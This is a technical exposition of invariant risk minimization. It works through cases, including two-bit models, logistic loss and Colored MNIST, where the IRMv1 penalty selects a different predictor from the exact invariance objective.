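# Cases where the IRMv1 penalty and the exact invariance objective disagree

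## The exact invariance objective and how IRMv1 simplifies it

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization* by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), is a method for training a predictor on data from several sources so that it also works on sources outside the training set. It looks for a predictor whose relation to the label is the same in every training source, on the guess that this relation will hold elsewhere too. The exact form of IRM is a constrained optimization problem that defines invariance and is very hard to solve. The practical form, IRMv1, instead adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classification, still uses IRMv1 as the usual substitute for the exact form. Because IRMv1 gives up part of the exact objective, the two forms can select different predictors from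 the same data.

### Environments and the exact objective

In photographs, most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, so a neural network trained to tell them apart can label most training pictures correctly from the colour of the ground, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), does not prevent this, because it minimizes the average loss over all the training data pooled together, and using the colour of the ground lowers that average. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026), by one of the inventors of IRM, says that the network usually learns a simple shortcut for the majority of pictures and memorizes the labels of the exceptions.

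Pooling hides the useful fact that the link between cows and grass is stronger in some places than in others. In Arjovsky and colleagues' example, 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass, and 90% in another's. Each country is an *environment*, meaning one distribution over inputs X and labels Y. The colour of the ground is an *unstable feature* because its relation to the label changes between environments. The shape of the animal is hopefully a *stable feature*.

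Let Y be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. A predictor f maps a picture to a real number, and its risk in environment e, written R_e(f), is its average loss there. The loss is either half the squared error, ½(f(X) − Y)², or the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−Y·f(X))). These are the conventions of Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*. IRM splits the predictor into a representation φ, which extracts something from the picture, and a classifier w, which turns that something into a prediction, so that f(x) = w(φ(x)). The exact objective is then

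$$\min_{\varphi,\,w}\ \sum_e R_e(w\circ\varphi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w\circ\varphi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

The exact invariance objective is to find the representation φ with the lowest total risk among those for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. Optimal means that no function of φ, of any form, has lower risk in that environment.

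That last point is what ties the constraint to stability. Since w can be any function, one can choose its value at each representation value z separately. Under squared loss, the best output a at z minimizes the average of ½(a − Y)² over the inputs with φ(X) = z. The derivative of that average is a minus the mean label, so the best output is the mean label itself. Under logistic loss the best output is log((1 + m)/(1 − m)), where m is again the mean label at z, and different values of m give different outputs. So one classifier can be optimal everywhere only if

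$$\mathbb{E}_{e}[Y\mid\varphi(X)=z]=\mathbb{E}_{e'}[Y\mid\varphi(X)=z]$$

for every pair of environments e and e′ in which z occurs. The converse holds too, because a shared mean label defines a shared classifier. (If the representation determines the label completely, m is ±1 and the best logistic output is infinite. Kamath and colleagues handle that case by asking only for a classifier within any small ε of optimal.)

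Suppose each country has as many camels as cows, and camels stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass. If φ is the colour of the ground, the mean label on grass is 0.6 in the first country and 0.8 in the second. The best classifier differs between the countries, so colour fails the constraint. Suppose also that a shape detector is right on 70% of pictures in both countries. The mean label given "cow-shaped" is then 0.4 in both, and a classifier that outputs ±0.4 is optimal in both. The exact objective therefore allows shape and rules out colour, even though colour predicts the label better in each training country.

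The condition concerns only the mean label, so under squared loss the spread of the labels may differ between environments. In one regression example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the label noise has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, and the causal input still satisfies the condition. When there are only two possible labels, the mean determines the whole distribution, so equal means imply equal distributions. The condition also constrains only representation values that occur in more than one environment.

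### Three simplifications

The constraint makes the exact objective hard to solve. Checking it means solving an optimization problem over all functions of φ in each environment, inside the outer search for φ. Arjovsky and colleagues make three simplifications to get IRMv1. Their derivation first turns the constraint into a penalty, but the effect of the other two changes is easier to see with the constraint still in place.

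One change makes the classifier linear, so the representation φ(x) is a vector of d numbers and w takes a weighted sum of them. The same predictors can be reached for every d, so the classifier can be reduced to multiplication by a single number. Kamath and colleagues prove this by showing that, for any d, a predictor f can be reached exactly when no rescaling of f lowers its risk in any environment. Suppose f is an optimal linear classifier on some d-dimensional representation in every environment. Multiplying its weights by a constant gives another linear classifier, so no rescaling of f lowers its risk in any environment. Conversely, suppose no rescaling of f lowers its risk in any environment. Put f(x) in the first coordinate of a d-dimensional vector and zeros in the rest. Every linear classifier on that vector outputs a multiple of f, so the classifier that reads off the first coordinate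 is optimal in every environment.

The one remaining number is redundant, and the next step is to fix it at 1. Doubling φ and halving w leaves every prediction alone, so φ can absorb any multiplier. (Leaving it free would do harm once there is a penalty, since training could then shrink the penalty without changing a single prediction.) Representation and predictor are now the same function f, and the condition is that 1 is the best multiplier for f in every environment. Both losses are convex in the multiplier, so this happens exactly when the derivative of the risk vanishes at 1. The result is the *scalar-constrained objective*, which Kamath and colleagues write as IRM with a subscript S:

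$$\min_f\ \sum_e R_e(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \left.\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w\cdot f)\right|_{w=1}=0\ \text{ for every } e.$$

The remaining simplification replaces the hard constraint by a price. IRMv1 squares each derivative, multiplies it by a *penalty weight* λ, and adds it to the risk:

$$\min_f\ \sum_e\left[R_e(f)+\lambda\left(\left.\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w\cdot f)\right|_{w=1}\right)^2\right].$$

At λ = 0 this is ERM. As λ goes to infinity it becomes the scalar-constrained objective.

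IRMv1 uses a squared derivative because a more obvious penalty, the distance between the classifier in use and the best classifier for each environment, jumps at the right answer and can reward the wrong one. Arjovsky and colleagues tried the distance penalty on a regression with one stable and one unstable input, where a coefficient c sets how much of the unstable input the representation keeps. The right answer is c = 0. For any tiny nonzero c, the best classifier undoes the shrinkage with a huge coefficient, so the distance is huge. The distance then falls back towards zero as c grows, which rewards using the unstable input. The squared derivative involves no division and is a smooth polynomial with an easily reached minimum at c = 0.

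The effect of a given λ depends on whether the squared error is halved, as it is here. Using the full squared error doubles the risk and quadruples the squared derivative, so the same λ weights the penalty twice as heavily relative to the risk. The sample code of Arjovsky and colleagues uses the full squared error and weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the risk, which corresponds to λ = 200,000 with half the squared error. To estimate the penalty, the code splits each batch in two, computes the derivative on each half, and multiplies the two results, because squaring a single noisy estimate would overstate the penalty on average.

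Of the three steps, only restricting the classifier to linear maps introduces an error that raising λ cannot correct. Fixing the multiplier at 1 changes no solution. A finite λ makes the constraint approximate, but raising λ corrects this. With the linear restriction, IRMv1 approaches the scalar-constrained objective as λ grows, rather than the exact one.

### The conditional error

How much the linear restriction loses becomes clear once both constraints are in the same terms. For an output value v, let μ(v) be the mean label that v implies. Under squared loss μ(v) = v. Under logistic loss v stands for the log-odds of a cow, and μ(v) = tanh(v/2). The *conditional error* in environment e is the gap between the implied mean and the actual one:

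$$c_e(v)=\mu(v)-\mathbb{E}_e[Y\mid f(X)=v].$$

*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier that assigns some patients a 0.9 probability of being ill. In one hospital 85% of those patients are ill, and in another 95% are. On the probability scale the conditional errors are +0.05 and −0.05, and this disagreement is a hint that the classifier relies on something unstable.

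The exact constraint is equivalent to c_e(v) = 0 at every output value that occurs, in every environment. Suppose f = w∘φ satisfies the constraint. For any function g, g∘f = g∘w∘φ is another classifier on φ, so no g lowers the risk of f in any environment. But if the conditional error at some v were not zero, changing the output at v alone would lower the risk. Conversely, if all conditional errors are zero, the identity classifier on φ = f is optimal in every environment. Statisticians call a predictor with zero conditional error calibrated, and Wald and colleagues prove the correspondence between calibration in every environment and invariance. The classifier has to be optimal as well as the representation invariant. If the shape predictor above gave ±0.8 instead of ±0.4, the mean label given each output would still agree across countries, but every conditional error would be 0.4 in size,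 and halving the outputs would remove it. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) extends the correspondence to approximate invariance, so that a small calibration error limits how much any g could lower the risk.

The scalar constraint is much weaker. Under squared loss,

$$\left.\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w\cdot f)\right|_{w=1}=\mathbb{E}_e\big[f(X)\,(f(X)-Y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_e\big[f(X)\,c_e(f(X))\big].$$

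The first equality follows from differentiation. The second follows from grouping the inputs by their output, since f is constant within each group and Y averages to its conditional mean. Under logistic loss, the same calculation gives the last expression times ½. The scalar constraint therefore sets one number per environment to zero, the mean of the output times the conditional error. For a predictor with fifty distinct outputs and two environments, the exact constraint imposes a hundred equations and the scalar constraint imposes two.

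Two equations are enough to detect a predictor that uses a single unstable feature in the simplest way. Let f output +0.7 on grass and −0.7 on sand, which is the best use of colour alone for the pooled data from the two countries. On grass, the conditional error is 0.7 − 0.6 = +0.1 in the first country and 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1 in the second. By symmetry, the errors on sand have the opposite signs. Output times error is therefore +0.07 everywhere in the first country and −0.07 everywhere in the second, so the values within each country don't cancel when averaged. This predictor has a total risk of 0.51, compared with 0.84 for the shape predictor, and its squared derivatives sum to 0.0098, compared with zero. Of the two, the colour predictor has the lower IRMv1 objective when λ is below about 34, and the shape predictor has the lower objective when λ is above that.

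### What passes the scalar constraint

Every invariant predictor also satisfies the scalar constraint. If the conditional error is zero at every output, so is any average of it. The same conclusion follows from the definition of the exact constraint, which requires that no function g applied to the output of f improves on f, because multiplying by a constant is one such function. This is the inclusion in Lemma 4 of Kamath and colleagues.

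The converse fails when errors of opposite sign cancel within each environment. Suppose a predictor uses only the ground, which is grass, road or sand equally often, and outputs the pooled mean label for each type. The two countries now have the mean labels below.

| Ground | Output | Mean label, country A | Mean label, country B | Output × error, A | Output × error, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
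| Grass | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.06 | +0.06 |
| Road | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| Sand | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the last two columns sums to zero, so the penalty is exactly zero in both countries. But the mean label on a road is 0.1 in one country and 0.5 in the other, and no ground type has a stable relation to the label. The only invariant predictor here ignores the ground and outputs 0.3, the overall mean label in both countries, for every picture. The exact objective selects this predictor, which has a total risk of 0.91. The predictor in the table has a total risk of 0.85. Its outputs are the pooled means, so it is also the ERM predictor. Because it has the lowest possible risk and zero penalty, it is the IRMv1 solution at every λ.

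The sand row contains a smaller loophole. The penalty multiplies each conditional error by the corresponding output, so when the output for sand is 0, the mean label there does not affect the penalty.

IRMv1 penalizes f only when rescaling it could lower the risk in some environment. With half the squared error as the loss, replacing f with the best function of f would lower the risk in environment e by ½E_e[c_e(f)²]. Replacing it with the best multiple of f would lower the risk by (E_e[f·c_e(f)])²/(2E_e[f²]), which is never more. In the table, the first reduction is 0.01 and the second is 0 in each country.

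I chose those numbers to make the cancellation exact, so the example doesn't show whether it happens in practice.

Arjovsky and colleagues had raised the same question in 2019. They knew that with a linear classifier, non-invariant predictors can have zero penalty, as the *zero predictor* does, which outputs 0 for every input. They expected the risk term to discard it because it predicts badly, and argued that minimizing the risk would in general push f towards outputs that no function could improve. But they left open whether the two terms together would rule out every non-invariant predictor. They had a positive result for linear data with enough sufficiently varied environments, but none for nonlinear predictors.

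Kamath and colleagues showed two years later that such predictors exist, even with two binary features and squared loss. In that setting, the scalar-constrained objective can yield a predictor that relies on the unstable feature more than the ERM predictor does.

### Two ways to go wrong

IRMv1 can select a wrong predictor whose penalty is exactly zero, as in the table. Raising λ does not help, because λ multiplies zero. More data from the same environments does not help either, because the errors cancel in the distributions themselves. Removing such a predictor requires a different penalty or environments in which the errors do not cancel.

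IRMv1 can also select a wrong predictor whose penalty is small but not zero. Whether it does depends on λ and on anything that changes the size of the derivative, such as the scale of the outputs or how far apart the training environments are. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) constructs a predictor that equals the best invariant predictor on nearly all the training data and the ERM predictor on the rest. Its penalty shrinks with the square of the fraction of training data where it equals the ERM predictor, but on a test distribution far enough from the training ones, it matches the ERM predictor on nearly all the data.

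Small penalties also arise without any such construction. Let f be b times the colour of the ground (+1 for grass, −1 for sand), and let m_e be the mean label on grass in environment e. The derivative is b² − b·m_e, and its square is b²m_e² − 2b³m_e + b⁴. If a network computes b as the product of two of its weights, the leading term is of fourth order in those weights, so its gradient fades quickly as they shrink. Wang, He and Cui (2026) find this pattern for IRM in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, with a fourth-order term followed by a negative sixth-order term and a positive eighth-order term. They predict that fourth-order penalties reduce reliance on an unstable feature gradually but never remove it at any finite λ, whereas a penalty with a second-order term can remove it completely at a finite λ. IRM's higher-order terms complicate this prediction, and in their experiments reliance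 on the unstable feature did not always fall steadily as λ rose.

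## Two binary features with squared loss

The exact objective and the scalar-constrained objective can lead to different predictors even with only two binary inputs. Kamath and colleagues show this with a model in which the label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input X₁ equals Y with its sign flipped with probability α, and X₂ equals Y with its sign flipped with probability β. The two flips are independent given Y. X₁ is a stable feature because α is the same in every environment, while X₂ is unstable because β changes. In the cow-and-camel example, X₁ could be the output of a shape detector and X₂ the colour of the ground.

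The main example has α = 0.1 and two training environments, with β = 0.2 and β = 0.25. The test environment has β = 0.9, so the unstable bit usually disagrees with the label there. Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024) recompute this example in *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*, but they draw X₁ first and flip it with probability α to get the label. This gives the same joint distribution, so the causal direction between the label and the stable feature makes no difference here.

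Finding the exact solution takes only a little counting. There are four possible inputs, and a representation sorts them into groups. The mean label of any single input depends on β. For example, when both bits are +1 the mean label is 0.946 in the first training environment and 0.929 in the second. A representation that leaves some input alone in a group therefore violates the exact constraint. What remains is to put all four inputs together, or to split them into two pairs, which one can do in three ways:

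- Pairing by X₁ gives mean labels of ±0.8 in every environment.
- Pairing by X₂ gives ±0.6 in one training environment and ±0.5 in the other, so it fails.
- Pairing by whether the bits agree gives a mean label of 0 in both groups, as does putting everything together.

So the only invariant predictors are 0.8·X₁ and the zero predictor. The exact objective selects 0.8·X₁, which has a risk of 0.18 in every environment, including the test environment.

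### Bottou's solution of the scalar constraint

Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, found a short way to solve the scalar constraint for this model, and Kamath and colleagues give the derivation in their appendix. It covers predictors of the form f = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂. These are the predictors on two bits whose output changes sign when both bits do, which is a natural restriction because the model itself is symmetric between the two labels. (The restriction does exclude some solutions, which come up further on.)

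Write a = 1 − 2α for the average of X₁Y, and b = 1 − 2β for the average of X₂Y. In the main example a is 0.8, and b is 0.6 in one training environment and 0.5 in the other. Since the bits make their mistakes independently, the average of X₁X₂ is ab. The derivative in the scalar constraint is the average of f² minus the average of fY, so the constraint in an environment with parameter b is

$$w_1^2+w_2^2+2ab\,w_1w_2 = a\,w_1+b\,w_2.$$

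This is the equation of an ellipse in the plane of w₁ and w₂. The ellipse passes through the origin, and the point diametrically opposite the origin is the best predictor for that environment alone. Scaling all outputs up slightly would lower the risk for a predictor inside the ellipse, and scaling them down slightly would lower it for one outside. A predictor satisfies the scalar constraint if it lies on the ellipse of every training environment.

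Now take two environments with different values b and b′ and subtract one equation from the other. Every term without a b cancels, and what is left is

$$(b-b')\,w_2\,(2a\,w_1-1)=0.$$

So either w₂ = 0 or w₁ = 1/(2a).

If w₂ = 0, the ellipse equation reduces to w₁² = a·w₁. The solutions are w₁ = 0, the zero predictor, and w₁ = a, the invariant predictor a·X₁.

If w₁ = 1/(2a), the term 2ab·w₁w₂ on the left equals b·w₂, and so cancels the same term on the right. Only 1/(4a²) + w₂² = 1/2 is left, which gives

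$$w_2=\pm\sqrt{\tfrac12-\tfrac1{4a^2}}.$$

The square root is real and nonzero only if a² is greater than 1/2, which means α is below about 0.146 or above about 0.854. For these values of α, the two ellipses cross at four points instead of two.

For α = 0.1 the extra solutions are w₁ = 0.625 and w₂ = ±0.331. I call the one with the plus sign the *mixed predictor*. I will rarely use the one with the minus sign, because it gives the unstable bit a negative weight and does badly in training. Below are all four solutions and the ERM predictor, which does not satisfy the constraint. The outputs are for X₁ = +1 and change sign for X₁ = −1.

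| Predictor | w₁ | w₂ | Output, bits agree | Output, bits differ | Risk, β = 0.2 | Risk, β = 0.25 | Risk, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Invariant | 0.800 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| Mixed | 0.625 | 0.331 | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.151 | 0.167 | 0.382 |
| Mixed, minus sign | 0.625 | −0.331 | 0.294 | 0.956 | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.118 |
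| ERM | 0.692 | 0.246 | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.150 | 0.161 | 0.304 |

The mixed predictor has the lowest training risk of the four solutions, so the scalar-constrained objective selects it. On the test environment, its risk is more than twice that of the invariant predictor and also higher than that of ERM. Kamath and colleagues report an ERM loss of 0.28 for the test environment, but the ERM predictor for this example gives 0.30, the value Jin and colleagues also report. The order of the three predictors is the same with either value.

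### How the errors cancel

The mixed predictor uses the unstable bit, so its conditional errors cannot all be zero. It outputs 0.956 when the bits agree, which is too high in both training environments, and 0.294 when they differ, which is too low in both. The two errors cancel exactly when multiplied by the output and averaged.

| Environment | Bits | Share of inputs | Output | Mean label | Conditional error | Share × output × error |
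|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.2 | agree | 0.74 | 0.956 | 0.946 | +0.010 | +0.0069 |
| β = 0.2 | differ | 0.26 | 0.294 | 0.385 | −0.090 | −0.0069 |
| β = 0.25 | agree | 0.70 | 0.956 | 0.929 | +0.027 | +0.0182 |
| β = 0.25 | differ | 0.30 | 0.294 | 0.500 | −0.206 | −0.0182 |

A small error on the common, large outputs balances a large error on the rare, small ones. In the second environment, the error is more than seven times as large when the bits differ as when they agree, but inputs with differing bits are less than half as common and their outputs are less than a third of the size.

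The algebra also explains why the mixed predictor relies on the unstable bit more than the ERM predictor does. When the unstable bit becomes more reliable, b rises and the bits agree more often. The outputs are then larger on average, so the average of f² rises at the rate 2a·w₁w₂. The average of fY also rises, at the rate w₂. The scalar constraint can hold in both environments only if these two rates are equal. This requires either w₂ = 0, so that neither average changes, or w₁ = 1/(2a), so that both change by the same amount.

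The ERM predictor has w₁ = 0.692, close to 0.625. Lowering w₁ to 0.625 makes the rates match but also weakens the predictor, so w₂ has to rise from 0.246 to 0.331 to bring the average of f² back up to the average of fY. Near the ERM predictor, the easiest way to satisfy the constraint is therefore to put less weight on the stable bit and more on the unstable bit.

### Why the scalar-constrained objective selects it

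On the set of predictors that satisfy the scalar constraint, the average of f² equals the average of fY, and the risk simplifies. Half the average of (f − Y)² becomes

$$R_e(f)=\tfrac12\big(1-\mathbb{E}_e[f(X)\,Y]\big).$$

Minimizing risk under the constraint is therefore the same as maximizing the average of fY. That average is a² = 0.64 for the invariant predictor. For the mixed predictor it is 1/2 + b·w₂, which is 0.70 in the first training environment and 0.67 in the second.

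With several training environments, only the mean of b matters, and the mixed predictor wins if that mean exceeds (a² − 1/2)/w₂. For α = 0.1 this comes to 0.423, which corresponds to an average β of about 0.29. The training average in the main example is 0.225, comfortably below that. In general, the mixed predictor has lower risk than the invariant one when the average β is below

$$\tfrac12\left(1-a\sqrt{2a^2-1}\right).$$

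The threshold is 0.146 for α = 0.05 and 0.431 for α = 0.14. It stays close to 3α over most of the range in which the mixed predictor exists. The scalar-constrained objective therefore selects a predictor that uses the unstable bit even when that bit is wrong nearly three times as often as the stable one.

In the main example, the mixed predictor has lower risk than the invariant one in each training environment, so giving the environments different positive weights would not change the choice between them. Raising the penalty weight would not change it either, because both predictors have zero penalty.

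*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) explains the second point using the Pareto front, the set of predictors for which no other predictor is at least as good on every objective and better on one. Its example keeps α at 0.1 and uses β = 0.11 and β = 0.4. The mixed predictor has a higher risk than the invariant one in the second environment (0.217 against 0.18) but a lower total risk (0.338 against 0.36). With risk and penalty as the two objectives, the invariant predictor is not on the Pareto front, so no value of λ can make IRMv1 select it.

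At finite λ, the IRMv1 solution lies between the ERM predictor and the mixed predictor. Jin and colleagues find that as λ increases from zero, the output for differing bits moves steadily towards zero, so the solution relies more on the unstable bit. Raising λ in response to poor test results would therefore make them worse.

### More environments of the same kind

Adding a third environment does not tighten either constraint here. With two environments, the exact constraint already excludes every predictor that uses X₂. The scalar constraint still allows some of these predictors, and a third environment does not exclude them.

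A predictor that satisfies the scalar constraint for two values of β satisfies it for all of them. An environment with parameter β is a mixture of two extreme environments, one where the unstable bit is always right, with weight 1 − β, and one where it is always wrong, with weight β. The derivative in the constraint is an average over the data distribution, so for a fixed predictor f it is a straight-line function of β, and if it is zero at two values of β, it is zero at all of them.

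Kamath and colleagues show in Proposition 5 that any two training environments with the same α and different β impose the same scalar constraint as the infinite family. The argument doesn't depend on the form of the loss, so the result also holds for logistic loss.

A predictor that satisfies the constraint can still make large errors in the test environment. At β = 0.9 the mixed predictor still has a derivative of exactly zero. When the bits agree, which happens for 18% of inputs, their evidence cancels and the mean label is 0, but the predictor outputs 0.956. When they differ, the mean label is 0.976, but the predictor outputs 0.294. Rescaling the outputs cannot reduce the risk, because any gain on one group would be matched or exceeded by a loss on the other. The best function of the same outputs would cut the risk from 0.382 to 0.110.

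Adding environments changes the average β, which can change which solution has the lowest training risk. Adding one with β = 0.9 to the main example raises the average to 0.45, and the invariant predictor then has the lowest risk. This changes the risk term but not the constraint, and it requires training data from something like the test environment.

An environment that differs in some other respect could exclude the mixed predictor. Suppose that in a third environment the bits have the same error rates as before but tend to be wrong about the same pictures, perhaps because fog obscures both the shape and the ground. The average of X₁X₂ is then some number c larger than ab, and the derivative for the mixed predictor becomes 2(c − ab)w₁w₂, or about 0.41(c − ab), which is not zero. The invariant predictor is unaffected because it ignores X₂. Excluding the mixed predictor therefore depends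 on the number of independent ways in which the environments differ, and environments in the two-bit family differ in only one.

### Predictors that treat the two labels differently

Bottou's derivation finds four predictors because it considers only those that change sign with their inputs. Chen and colleagues make the same restriction in their analysis of the model and note that further solutions appear without it. A general predictor on two bits has four free outputs, which one can write as

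$$f=w_0+w_1X_1+w_2X_2+w_3X_1X_2.$$

The scalar constraint gives two equations in four unknowns, which leaves a continuous family of solutions. One of them might outperform the mixed predictor.

The model's symmetry makes this manageable. The two new terms contribute nothing to the average of fY, and they have no cross terms with the old ones in the average of f². They only add w₀² + w₃² + 2ab·w₀w₃ to it. Subtracting the constraints for two environments, and using the fact that 2|w₀w₃| is at most w₀² + w₃², one finds that suitable values of w₀ and w₃ exist exactly when

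$$(w_1+w_2)^2\le a\,w_1+\frac{w_2}{a}\quad\text{and}\quad (w_1-w_2)^2\le a\,w_1-\frac{w_2}{a}.$$

Each inequality describes the inside of a parabola, so together they describe a convex region with curved sides. The corners of the region are Bottou's solutions. The risk is still half of 1 minus the average of fY. It is linear in w₁ and w₂, so the predictor with the lowest risk is at a corner or on a curved side.

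In the main example it is at the corner that corresponds to the mixed predictor. Allowing asymmetric predictors therefore changes nothing there. It does change the boundary cases:

- With α = 0.1, the best solution is the mixed predictor only when the average β is below about 0.262. Between 0.262 and 0.325 it is an asymmetric predictor. At an average of 0.29, for instance, it outputs ±0.874 when the bits agree, but +0.833 or −0.342 when they differ, depending on which bit is positive. The invariant predictor wins only above 0.325, and not from 0.29 as the symmetric analysis suggests.
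- With α between 0.146 and 0.25, Bottou's extra solutions do not exist, yet the objectives can still disagree. With α = 0.2 and training environments at β = 0.1 and β = 0.2, an asymmetric predictor has an average risk of 0.3182, against 0.32 for the invariant one. On the test environment its risk is 0.339.
- With α between 0.25 and 0.75, the invariant predictor has the lowest risk for every possible set of training environments.

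The differences in the second case are small, and a network would have to learn a rather odd solution to benefit from them. Still, the disagreement can continue up to α = 0.25, even though the symmetric extra solutions disappear at α = 0.146.

### Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST, the original benchmark for IRMv1, is the two-bit model with α = 0.25, where X₁ is the digit's group (0 to 4 or 5 to 9) and X₂ is the colour. Arjovsky and colleagues made it from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They give each image a preliminary label based on its digit's group, then flip that label with probability 0.25 to get the final one. They colour the image red or green according to the final label, with an error rate of 0.1 or 0.2 in the training environments and 0.9 in the test environment.

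With 25% label noise, a is 0.5, and the formula for the extra solutions contains the square root of 1/2 − 1, which is not a real number, so there are no extra solutions. The ellipses meet only at the zero predictor and at the invariant predictor, 0.5·X₁, which has the lower risk. The scalar-constrained objective and the exact objective therefore select the same predictor, and the benchmark could not have revealed that they ever differ. Lowering the label noise to 10% is enough to make them disagree, even though it makes the stable feature more reliable and the task easier.

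Arjovsky and colleagues plotted the frequency of the label against the network's output separately for each environment, a check that would have detected the mixed predictor. If the predictor is invariant, the curves coincide. The curves for their IRM-trained network were closer together than those for ERM, but they still differed at the extremes of the output range. For the mixed predictor, the plot would show that at an output of 0.294, the mean label is 0.385 in one training environment and 0.5 in the other.

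Kamath and colleagues trained networks on Colored MNIST in 100 random configurations, and the networks did not follow the two-bit calculation in every respect. Chen and colleagues later reported test accuracies on the original benchmark and on a version with the main example's numbers, α = 0.1 and β = 0.2 and 0.25. They trained a four-layer network for 500 epochs and averaged over ten runs. For IRMv1, they searched over penalty weights from 10 to 100,000 and over the number of initial epochs without a penalty. The table compares their results with the accuracy the two-bit predictors would have in the test environment.

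| Training method | Original, two-bit model | Original, network | Main example, two-bit model | Main example, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10% | 17.1% | 90% | 73.3% |
| Scalar-constrained (two-bit) or IRMv1 (network) | 75% | 67.3% | 90% | 76.8% |

On the original benchmark, the networks behave roughly as the model predicts. ERM relies on colour and fails when the correlation between colour and label reverses, while IRMv1 relies mostly on the digit.

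On the modified version, the model predicts 90% accuracy for both methods, even though their risks are very different. The ERM predictor and the mixed predictor both give more weight to X₁ than to X₂, so the sign of the output always matches the stable bit, and classifying by sign gives the same decisions as the invariant predictor. The predictors differ only in the size of their outputs, which affects squared loss but not accuracy. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect this failure, and a tie between IRMv1 and ERM would be consistent with the theory.

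However, the networks did not tie at 90%. Both fell well short, and IRMv1 was 3.5 points ahead. Part of the shortfall must come from something the two-bit model leaves out. That model supplies the digit as a clean bit, whereas a network recognises some digits confidently and others hardly at all, and when it is unsure, the colour can decide its prediction. An oracle network in the same comparison reached 86.5%, so imperfect digit recognition alone accounts for only a few points of the shortfall, and most of the rest is probably due to colour.

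By that reasoning IRMv1 should have done worse than ERM, but it did better. The mixed predictor outputs only 0.294 when the bits conflict, compared with 0.446 for ERM, so an unclear digit should change its decision more easily. This result counts against applying the two-bit prediction directly to networks, but how much is hard to say. The IRMv1 accuracies had a standard deviation of 3.2 points across runs, nearly as large as the gap. Chen and colleagues also chose the hyperparameters using validation data from the test distribution, which favours any setting where training happened to stop at a predictor that relies less on colour, whether or not it is close to the minimum of the IRMv1 objective. They found that the accuracy of IRMv1 depended heavily on the penalty weight and the number of initial epochs, and that this dependence was stronger on the modified version than on the original.

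Jin and colleagues keep the predictor linear but add Gaussian noise to both binary inputs, with a different mean and variance in each training environment. The best multiple of the stable input then differs slightly between environments, so no multiple except zero satisfies the scalar constraint, not even 0.8·X₁. The ellipses share only the origin. For λ between about a thousand and about 41 million, the IRMv1 solution relies more on the unstable input than it does without noise. Above that range, it jumps to the zero predictor, which has a risk of 0.5 in every environment.

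This collapse is due in large part to the linear predictor. The noise is small compared with the distance between −1 and +1, so a representation that rounded each input to the nearer value would recover the original bits almost perfectly, along with all four of Bottou's solutions. A network could learn this rounding, which would recreate the main example, where the invariant predictor satisfies the constraint but the mixed predictor has lower risk.

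## The same two features with logistic loss

The mixed predictor in the two-bit example is a solution for squared loss, but classifiers usually train on logistic loss. The exact constraint depends only on mean labels, so the only invariant predictors in the two-bit model are still the zero predictor and a multiple of the stable bit. Under logistic loss that multiple is L = log((1 − α)/α), the log-odds that the stable bit matches the label. The scalar constraint depends on the loss because it weights each conditional error by the output, which is a log-odds under logistic loss and a mean label under squared loss.

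### One temperature per environment

Under logistic loss, where an output f implies a mean label of tanh(f/2), the scalar constraint is

$$\mathbb{E}_e\big[f(X)\,(\tanh(f(X)/2)-Y)\big]=0\quad\text{for every training environment } e.$$

The exact constraint requires the mean label at every output value v to be tanh(v/2). This function is the same in every environment, so the mean label at each v must be too. The scalar constraint only equates the average of fY with the average of f·tanh(f/2). The second average depends on how often each output occurs, so both averages can change together across environments while the relation between output and label also changes. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the failure of IRMv1 to replacing the condition at every output value with its average.

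The constraint can also be understood through temperature scaling, a common repair for overconfident classifiers. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) describes it as dividing all outputs by a positive number T, the temperature, chosen to minimize log loss on a calibration set. A T above 1 softens the predicted probabilities and a T below 1 sharpens them, but the predicted class never changes. Dividing by T is the same as multiplying by 1/T, so a predictor satisfies the scalar constraint when the best temperature, fitted separately in each environment, is always 1.

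More classes do not bring more tests. If f_k is the output for class k and p_k the predicted probability, the derivative is the average over examples of

$$\sum_k f_k\,\big(p_k-\mathbf 1[Y=k]\big),$$

which is still one number per environment. The exact constraint requires every class probability to be right at every combination of outputs. With a single multiplier, overconfidence about cows can cancel underconfidence about goats. *Robust Object Detection of Underwater Robot based on Domain Generalization* (2025) carries the same design over to an object detector: one factor multiplies the scores of all classes, in all candidate boxes, before the penalty sums their losses.

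### The extra solutions

Kamath and colleagues give a logistic example with α = 0.05 and training environments at β = 0.1 and β = 0.2. They solve the constraint numerically and find the zero predictor, the invariant predictor and two extra solutions. For X₁ = +1, one extra solution outputs 4.985 when the bits agree and 0.904 when they differ, and the other swaps the two values. The signs are reversed for X₁ = −1.

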